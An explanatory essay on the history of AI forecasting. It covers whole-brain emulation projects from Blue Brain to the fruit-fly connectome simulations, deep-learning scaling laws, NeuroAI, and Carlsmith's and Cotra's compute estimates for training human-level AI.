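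The plan assumes that the brain's workings can be simplified below some level of detail. Computers have such a level, since a program can imitate an old computer by tracking its bits without simulating the electric currents in its chips. If small-scale events in the brain affect large-scale ones in ways that no simplified rule can capture, emulation is not feasible. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this an open scientific question that experiments on small circuits could help answer.

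### How much computation a copy needs

To estimate the computation, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. A model that follows voltages and currents inside each neuron, for example, divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments. At 1,000 FLOP per update and 10,000 updates per second, the total is

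10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² FLOP/s

The table below gives the earliest dates at which they expected hardware to run each model in real time. Each model includes the detail of the models above it.

| What the model follows | FLOP/s | Date on the supercomputer trend | Date for $1 million of ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
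| Voltages and currents inside neurons | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The roadmap has two errors. Its spiking model has 10¹⁵ connections, each updated 1,000 times per second at 10 FLOP per update, which makes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the figure given. The roadmap also labels the supercomputer dates as dates for a $1 million machine, but they start from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million. A buyer with $1 million would have to wait about seven years longer. Both errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the level of detail. The range that most workshop participants favoured runs from the second row to the fourth, and those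 rows are 25 years apart on the supercomputer trend.

Even the roadmap's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the spiking model is roughly 30,000 times Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, which is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s by Grace's conversion. The roadmap's higher figure, 10²² FLOP/s, is about 300 million times Moravec's estimate. Moravec's edge detectors did not have to represent the retina's individual cells, but an emulator has to represent every cell and connection, because nobody knows which of them it could leave out. The spiking model also recalculates each connection 1,000 times a second, although on average a spike arrives no more than once a second.

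Someone who understood the brain's algorithms could skip most of these calculations. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a general trade-off in which a coarser model needs less computation but requires its builders to understand more. Molecules obey well-known physical laws, but the brain has far too many of them to simulate. A model of the brain's high-level functions might run on a small computer if anyone knew how to write it.

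### Markram's promise of a human brain within ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, was already building a detailed brain simulation. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that his Blue Brain Project could build a human brain within ten years. If it succeeded, he said, "we will send to TED in 10 years a hologram to talk to you", according to the transcript of Film Platform's *InSilico* (2024). Noah Hutton, who made the film, had been hearing from other scientists that answers to the deepest questions about the brain might be centuries away.

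In *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, Markram described four years of work on a small part of the rodent brain as a proof of concept that his team was scaling up. By then the project had modeled one neocortical column, a small piece of cortex, according to a BBC report quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Bold Predictions on Artificial Brains* (2009). The column contained "tens of thousands" of neurons, each one different. A human brain has one million to nine million times as many. The supercomputer trend in the roadmap implied a machine only about 500 times as fast after ten years.

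The roadmap's table suggests a similar shortfall. Blue Brain modelled the voltages and currents inside neurons, which would take 10²² FLOP/s for a whole human brain in real time. The supercomputer trend reaches that speed in 2033, or around 2029 for a buyer who spends $1 billion instead of $100 million. A simulation could run slower than real time on a less powerful computer, but Fugaku, the billion-dollar supercomputer of 2020, would have needed about seven hours to simulate one second of brain activity, too slow for a hologram to hold a conversation. Markram would have needed a model that required much less computation as well as a faster computer, and some of the detail he was collecting would then have been unnecessary.

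insideHPC's *Building a Brain inside a Supercomputer* (2012) describes the project's aims as mainly biomedical, so AI was not its main purpose. Markram told the Oxford audience that a synthetic brain would help researchers find treatments for mental illness, and in *Scientific American* he compared the planned simulation to a flight simulator for travelling through the brain. He also expected the project to lead to more powerful computers, and insideHPC reports that he told the magazine *Seed* that a full simulated brain might be able to do "everything". Anyone who used his ten-year claim as an AI forecast was relying on that statement, because a simulation can be useful for testing drugs even if it can't reason or talk.

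National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that in January 2013 the European Commission awarded Markram's Human Brain Project a grant of about a billion euros, despite objections from many neuroscientists. The hologram never came, and on the talk's tenth anniversary Orbiter (2019) noted that Markram had not succeeded.

### The bottleneck in the data

Markram and anyone else trying to copy a brain needed a map of its connections as well as a faster computer. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, as many as in a human brain by the roadmap's count. He used 27 processors, and each second of simulated activity took about seven weeks (4.2 million seconds). His program generated the connections at random because nobody had a map of the real ones. A computer a million times as fast would have cut the seven weeks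 to about four seconds, but it would still have simulated a random network rather than a copy of a real brain.

Later in 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat brain, and the work won a major prize in supercomputing. Markram wrote to IBM calling it a "hoax" and a "scam", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. The dispute showed how easily people could confuse a simulation's size with its accuracy. Neuroscientists had not agreed on how much detail a simulation needs, so no one could tell from the number of neurons which of the two men was closer to a working brain. The roadmap proposes better tests based on what the simulation does. It should first produce patterns of activity typical of a sleeping or waking brain, then the full range of the species' behaviour, and finally the memories and skills of the individual.

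Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of how the whole brain works, but it does require measuring a vast number of its parts and knowing how each kind behaves. Computers get faster because businesses and consumers pay for them, but few people outside brain research needed machines for slicing whole brains or software for identifying synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom considered progress in these areas the hardest to forecast.

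All the dates in Sandberg and Bostrom's table come from trends in computing, and they show when a computer could run the model if the data for it had already been collected. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning facilities. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling voltages and currents was enough, and they saw no obstacle in 2008 to attempting an invertebrate. Small animals were therefore a good early test, because if researchers had enough computing power for a worm or a fly and still could not copy its behaviour, the problem would have to lie in the data or the model.

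### The case for ignoring the brain

Many AI researchers thought the biology was a distraction. When Hawkins applied to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, scientists in its AI laboratory told him that nobody needed to study real brains to build intelligent machines. By his account, they believed a computer could do anything a brain could and saw no reason to limit themselves to nature's messy design. MIT rejected him in 1981. Hawkins was not a neutral witness, but the position he describes is sensible, because evolution had to build the brain out of living cells, and many of its features may be there to keep those cells alive or help them grow.

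Another objection was that a copy can resemble the brain and still lack what makes it work. Hawkins raised this objection to neural networks, arguing that a program does not become intelligent just because it, like the brain, consists of many connected units. His own plan was open to the same objection, because he could not be sure that prediction and hierarchy were the features that mattered. Brain emulation is meant to avoid choosing which features matter by copying everything down to a certain level of detail, but it fails if something essential happens below that level.

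Those who wanted to copy the brain could argue that it was the only working example of intelligence. If intelligence depends only on physical processes, a sufficiently exact copy of a brain would have to work, whereas programmers who ignored the brain had no proof that their methods would. But that does not make copying faster than other methods. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that AI might be built before a brain was emulated. They also thought that anyone who understood the brain at a high level could probably use that knowledge to build AI without copying a brain.

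## Deep learning's success and the results of the brain-copying projects, 2012–2026

Three years after Markram promised a human brain within a decade, computers began to improve quickly at recognising photographs, and later at translating, writing and programming. Engineers achieved this with deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from large amounts of data. They worked without a brain scan or a theory of the cortex. The teams trying to copy brains also made progress, but by 2026 their best results were complete wiring maps of the fruit fly and models that reproduced a few of its behaviours.

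### From photographs to text

In a 2012 contest, programs had five guesses to place each photograph in one of 1,000 categories, after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters. It missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Moravec had written his edge detectors by hand, but AlexNet learned its own from the examples. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. AlexNet's designers expected that faster cards and bigger datasets alone would improve the results.

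AlexNet's success was evidence against Hawkins's prediction that neural networks would disappoint until their designers understood the brain. Krizhevsky and his colleagues did not claim to understand the brain. Their network was similar in design to those of the late 1980s but much larger, and it easily beat programs that relied on hand-designed visual features.

The 2017 Google paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the type of network behind most later language models. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and carried a summary forward. A transformer compares the tokens (words or parts of words) in a passage directly with one another. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well one token's query matches another's key, turns the scores into percentages and uses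 them to mix the tokens' values. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the token "it" might draw heavily on "cat".

A transformer can process a whole passage at once during training because it doesn't have to finish one word before starting the next. This suits graphics processors, but it makes the network less like a brain, which is full of recurrent loops. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) criticises large language models for not using the potential of such loops.

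OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, but it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its input. OpenAI trained eight versions of different sizes on the same amount of text. The largest added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the sums right. The larger model did better because it was bigger and used more computation, not because anyone had written an arithmetic module for it.

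### Loss as a function of parameters and data

Earlier in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had measured how much language models gain from size, data and computation. They scored each model by its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. They trained networks with anywhere from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and also varied the networks' shape. Shape mattered little, since changing the ratio of width to depth forty-fold had only a slight effect. For computation C, spent as efficiently as possible, the loss followed a power law:

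L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that exponents in language-model experiments are often small, so even large increases in computation may reduce the loss only modestly.

This law implies that the loss would approach zero with enough computation. That is impossible for ordinary text, because even a perfect reader can't always know the next word. Later researchers therefore added a constant for this irreducible loss, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains. The best-known version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In some of these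 experiments they fixed the training compute and varied how they divided it between a larger model and more text. For a model with N parameters that reads D tokens once, they fitted the formula

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The number 1.69 is the irreducible loss. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes the term with N as the error that remains because a network of limited size can only approximate the ideal predictor. The term with D is the error from limited data. A model can make full use of more parameters or more text only if it has enough of the other.

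Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra computation for larger models. Hoffmann's team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they compared DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, with a new model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Each took 5 to 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, because the extra text lowers the data term more than the smaller size raises the parameter term. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.5% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%.

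For any amount of computation, a developer can use the formula to find the best split between N and D and predict the loss before training starts. With the exponents above, ten times as much computation removes about 30% of the reducible loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still finds approximate power laws for ordinary language models over the budgets it tested, but the exact formula is less certain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that a formula with separate terms for parameters and data often fits worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. Its experiments also produced power laws when small transformers learned to predict random walks on a network of points, although neither the walks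 nor the network contained any power law. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a special property of human language, and it isn't evidence that a transformer works like a brain.

The scaling laws also didn't show how much computation human-level ability needs, because they predict a model's loss, and nobody knew what loss corresponds to the ability of a competent engineer or scientist.

### The end of the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain

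When the Human Brain Project started in 2013, Markram again promised to simulate a human brain within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. In 2014 he and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut much of its research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left.

More than 150 scientists responded on 7 July with an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the project's approach "overly narrow", criticised its management and asked for a thorough review. They asked the Commission to give the money to individual investigators if the review could not secure the changes they wanted, and pledged to boycott the project's partner grants if the Commission refused. In February 2015 the project's board voted to dissolve the executive committee.

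The Human Brain Project had received €607 million by the time it ended in September 2023, and had not simulated a whole human brain. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 3,137 publications, and 155 institutions took part. Researchers produced an atlas of about 200 brain regions and a detailed map of about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory. They also started a trial with 356 patients to test whether models based on brain scans could improve epilepsy surgery. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist and member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

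This outcome is poor evidence about whether emulation is possible, because the project received about 40% less money than promised, changed direction several times and never had a connectome of a human brain. But Markram's timetable was clearly wrong, and a forecaster who relied on it in 2013 would have spent the next decade watching the wrong field while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were released.

Markram's older project, Blue Brain, closed at the end of 2024. Its best-known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in rat cortex. A later model had 4.2 million neurons, about a twenty-thousandth of the number in a human brain. Nobody had mapped the real connections, so the team inferred most of them from statistical rules. The models could help researchers study how such tissue behaves, but they were not copies of any particular animal's brain.

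### Simulated worms

The worm *C. elegans* is a fairer test of emulation, because researchers have its connectome and an ordinary computer can run the model. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that can crawl. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back, so the virtual worm can't adjust its movements to what it senses. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons, and it moves toward an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. It includes 136 of the real worm's roughly 300 neurons and doesn't yet reproduce other behaviours, such as learning.

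BAAIWorm's builders could check their models of only five representative neurons against recordings from individual cells. They grouped the remaining neurons by function to estimate their properties, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model is therefore partly copied from the worm and partly fitted to the worm's neural activity. If it fails at a new task, its builders may not know whether they copied something wrongly or left something out.

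Experiments on living worms show why the connectome was not enough. One team activated individual neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that accounts for them.

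Other researchers have trained neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity without modelling its biology. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Their error fell steadily as the researchers added data, much as it does in language models. If that trend held, predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

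### The fruit fly's connectome

In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Deep learning was already helping researchers map brains, although no one could yet use such a map to build AI. FlyWire's software traced most of the wiring automatically, which cut the human work per neuron from 11.2 hours in an earlier project to 19 minutes. Volunteers and staff still spent 33 person-years correcting errors.

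Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this connectome into a simulation the same year. They treated each neuron as a simple unit that accumulates incoming signals and fires at a threshold, and set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. They classed each neuron as exciting or inhibiting others according to the chemical it probably releases. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, choosing it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

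According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that wiring alone can explain a good deal about some circuits. But most of the tests concerned feeding and antenna cleaning, while automated studies of adult flies have identified more than 100 distinct behaviours. Unlike real neurons, the simulated ones are silent until something stimulates them. The model also has no body, and it leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the effects of chemicals that alter the state of the whole brain.

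A model of the fly's visual system shows how a connectome can help explain an algorithm. Its builders connected about 45,000 simulated neurons according to the fly's real wiring, then trained the network to detect motion in video. The trained neurons responded to light, darkness and direction of motion in ways that biologists had already observed in flies. When the builders altered the wiring or changed which connections were excitatory, the model performed worse. The project partly succeeded in re-implementing a brain's algorithm, but the team needed deep learning to estimate the connection strengths, which the map didn't show.

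### The "uploaded" flies of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and drank. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a body in a physics simulator. Shiu works for Eon, and Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* traces the brain model to his 2024 research. Futurism also says that research predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but the 2024 model had no body, and Zanichelli and colleagues' report gives the figure as 91%.

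Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, according to Carboncopies, a group that studies brain emulation and wants agreed standards for such claims. Neuroscientists asked how the model could control a body when it seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts that Eon then explained it had combined existing models of the brain and body, which only strengthened their objections. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that one of Eon's own advisers, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

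Biologists at the University of Washington answered Eon with *The digital sphinx*, in which they connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to adjust the artificial networks that joined the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Realistic walking is therefore weak evidence that a simulation contains the right brain, because the trained networks between brain and body can produce most of the behavior.

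The experiment doesn't prove that Eon's fly worked this way, because Eon had published no paper or code and the biologists had to choose their own task and training method. One peer reviewer said they should also have tested their suggestion that a random network would do equally well in place of the worm's connectome. Another noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might have helped with walking.

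Later in 2026, mappers released version 1.0 of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including its nerve cord. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that the map has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. Programmers soon connected it to video games such as *Doom*. Leong thought these demonstrations proved the map was useful in practice, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations he could inspect lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. For example, the fly in the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had learned one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

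### Mice, humans and the missing measurements

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The map includes about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same animal before scanning its brain. The mapped volume is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of its neurons. The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. The table compares figures from Zanichelli and colleagues for each animal, with the newer count for the fly's nervous system.

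| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All, in several worms | About half | Crawling and steering toward a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to see each spike | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenery |
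| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Whole central nervous system | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Activity in pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | Less than a millionth of the brain | Small areas, in patients | No behaviour |

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with enough detail to see each one. Electron microscopes still reveal little of a synapse's chemistry, and a scan of a dead brain can't show how connections change as the animal learns. Researchers need maps and recordings from the same individual to work out how structure determines activity. Such datasets are rare, though Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announced a preliminary one for a zebrafish larva.

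Computing speed is no longer the main obstacle to simulating the nervous systems of small animals. A single graphics processor can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one processor can also supply, and 1,000 to 2,000 gigabytes of memory, several times what the processor has. For the worm, at least, researchers had a connectome and enough computing power but lacked the measurements to make an accurate copy, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom had expected computing power to be a main obstacle.

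Mapping a brain could soon become much cheaper. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking alone. Its author thinks that new methods could produce the whole connectome in about five years for $100 million, and that a human emulation is plausible within a few decades. Researchers would still have to turn the map into a working model. Progress may also be slow because the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

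### What deep learning borrowed from the brain

Deep learning took some of its ideas from biology, so it is not a clear example of AI developed without neuroscience. Zador and colleagues go further and call neuroscience a critical driver of AI's progress. The clearest example of this borrowing is the artificial neuron. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough.

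Convolution, the method AlexNet used to find patterns in pictures, also has a biological source. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found around 1960 that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in one small part of the scene, while others respond over a wider area. A convolutional network likewise begins with small local detectors and combines their results. But it uses the same parameters for a detector at every position in the image, whereas a brain has separate synapses for each position.

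About fifty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and AlexNet. Zador and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect poor contact between neuroscience and AI. That can't explain the whole delay, because engineers had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits by 1989. Between 1989 and 2012, they mainly gained faster processors, larger collections of labelled images and some improvements in training. A forecaster watching neuroscience during those years would have had little warning of AlexNet.

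The history of reinforcement learning is more mixed. Zador and colleagues say that studies of animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired it. Psychologists did study how animals learn from reward long before programmers used the idea. But Richard Sutton published an important version of the algorithm in 1988, before the main evidence from neurons. The algorithm then helped to explain the brain in the 1990s, when neuroscientists showed that some neurons releasing the chemical dopamine signal a difference between expected and actual reward, similar to the one the algorithm uses.

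Backpropagation, the backward calculation that trains nearly all these networks, uses the chain rule from calculus to work out how much each parameter contributed to an error. Psychologists helped to popularize it in the 1980s, but they had not found it in a brain. Neuroscientists have long objected that the calculation requires the strengths of synapses further along the path, which a real neuron has no obvious way to get. Zador and colleagues think the brain solves the same problem very efficiently, by a mechanism that researchers have not yet found.

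Attention in a transformer shares a name and a general idea with attention in psychology, but Zador and colleagues describe the connection as loose. No one had found a transformer's queries, keys and values in the cortex. The calculation grew out of work on machine translation in 2014, when researchers needed a network to find the words in the original sentence that mattered for the next word of the translation.

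Next-word prediction has an even older source outside neuroscience. Around 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how well people could guess the next letter of an English text, and speech-recognition engineers later used word predictions to choose between phrases that sound alike. Hawkins deserves some credit for stressing prediction, but the builders of GPT-3 didn't need his theory of the neocortex.

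Borrowing a few ideas from the brain therefore worked, and the most useful of them were decades old by 2012. The forecast that AI would progress by re-implementing the brain's algorithms was wrong, since engineers built systems that write and program without knowing the cortex's algorithm. The forecast that AI would progress through emulation was also wrong, because no copy of a brain has contributed to a leading AI system. Engineers may still emulate a brain one day, and the partial successes with flies are modest evidence for this.

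### The case for NeuroAI

People who still expect AI to depend on neuroscience can reply that deep learning has not yet matched everything a brain does. Zador and colleagues made this argument in a position paper posted in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023. Its 27 authors include Hawkins, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, and the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They propose a field called NeuroAI, in which researchers would look for the principles of natural intelligence and use them in machines.

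They wrote that AI could beat anyone at chess, but no robot could fetch the chess set from a shelf, set up the pieces and play. They quoted Moravec's view that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older abilities to perceive and move, and inferred that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching those abilities. They therefore proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave like the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Researchers could begin with worms and flies and work up to primates.

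Their other main argument concerns energy. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts and would take about 5,700 years to use as much energy. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people can run many copies of a trained model and the brain's evolution also used a great deal of energy. Even so, it shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible, and engineers might learn how to achieve it from the brain's sparse spikes and recurrent circuits.

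This position is more modest than the one Hawkins held in 2004. Zador and colleagues say that neuroscience would accelerate AI and that new inspiration from it is "quite likely" to be necessary, which leaves room for progress without it. Language was the weakest part of their case, because language models improved rapidly soon after they wrote, mainly through more computation, more data and new training methods. Their argument about physical skills is harder to dismiss. It would fail if engineers used the same means to give robots a squirrel's agility and flexibility, and would gain support if doing so required a new discovery about animal brains.

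Some NeuroAI researchers want models that explain the brain, which is a different goal from building more capable machines. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should match both a person's behaviour and the brain's internal activity as closely as individuals match each other. An AI system could fail this test and still do a person's job. Feather and colleagues also say that the brain is not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence.

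In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues still argue that neuroscience could make AI more capable and efficient. They also acknowledge that the two fields had made significant progress in the preceding few years while remaining only loosely connected.

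## Estimating the computation needed to train human-level AI, 2020

By 2020 a $10,000 graphics processor could perform about as many operations per second as Moravec had estimated for the whole brain, yet no computer could do a typical office job. Deep learning offered an explanation. Engineers now created software by training neural networks, and training a network takes far more computation than running it. Anyone using the brain as a benchmark therefore had to estimate the computation needed to train a network as well as to run it.

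This made the forecast harder, but it partly answered the old objection that fast hardware is useless without the right software. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. An estimate of training compute therefore includes some of the work of finding the software. For instance, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about five million games against itself, and most of the computation went into those games.

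Carlsmith had estimated only how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at run time. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his answer to estimate how much computation training a system with roughly human ability would take, and when someone could afford it. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said that forecasters in Kurzweil's tradition had expected human-level AI between 2010 and 2030 because they underestimated how much it would take to find the program. She also thought opinion had split too sharply. Some people expected human-level AI any day because the hardware was already cheap, while others doubted that deep learning could produce it and thought it might be 70 years away.

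### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the FLOP/s. He relied most on the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's parts in just enough detail to perform the same tasks. Counting the signals that arrive at synapses gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A lot of processing may also happen inside neurons, but Cotra told Filan that this need not change the total much, because the brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. The insides of the neurons would dominate only if modelling one neuron took more than a thousand times as much computation as modelling one synapse. Carlsmith found arguments for both higher and lower figures, and thought those for lower figures were stronger.

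The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already do and scales up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave it less weight, largely because it raises the same doubts as Moravec's calculation. Estimates based on deep networks that model retinal neurons are higher than the mechanistic range, but he considered them very weak evidence. He considered estimates from the visual cortex slightly better evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

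Physics supplies an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so the most it could erase is

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, then about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Carlsmith did not think this argument was conclusive, but some of the experts he consulted were quite confident in arguments of this kind, and his other methods gave lower estimates. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed.

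The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information between their parts. Carlsmith had not checked the existing estimates and discussed the method mainly to encourage others to work on it.

Carlsmith's overall figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough but not necessarily the minimum, and it doesn't depend on neurons performing anything like FLOPs. The estimate assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly, which real machines often can't. Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of his simulated synapses, so his program had to regenerate the whole network at every step. Carlsmith also warned that neuroscientists had reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures than their colleagues would.

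### From the brain to a model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when someone would develop transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. More precisely, TAI would make economic growth ten times as fast, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She pictured a single trained model with many copies working throughout the economy. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and then when someone could afford to train one.

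Cotra started with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and multiplied it by ten, her guess at the net effect of two opposing considerations. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person and would not need every skill that helped our ancestors survive, which she estimated might save a factor of ten. But the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Paul Christiano had compared several and found that the artificial versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and record less detail. Solar panels are an exception because they convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, though they cost far more to make.

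In a summary of her work posted under *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Rohin Shah explained why some such adjustment is unavoidable. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s does not depend on the year in which it is made. If forecasters applied it directly to AI, they would conclude that a programmer in 1980 needed no more computation than one in 2020, even though algorithms had improved. The figure of 10¹⁶ therefore combines Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵, with a judgement about how good AI research was in 2020.

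### Parameters, data and the horizon

To get from run-time compute to training compute, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. If a language model reads a thousand times faster than a person, each second on the clock contains a thousand subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. That feedback comes almost at once when a model is learning to predict the next word, but it might take months when a model is learning to run a research programme.

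She estimated the number of parameters from the design of existing networks, which performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran. People speak about 2.5 words per second and react in about a quarter of a second, so she assumed the model would run between 0.1 and 10 times per second. Her central estimate was about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10¹⁶ would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. This is similar to the number of synapses in a brain, but she took the ratio of FLOP to parameters from machine learning.

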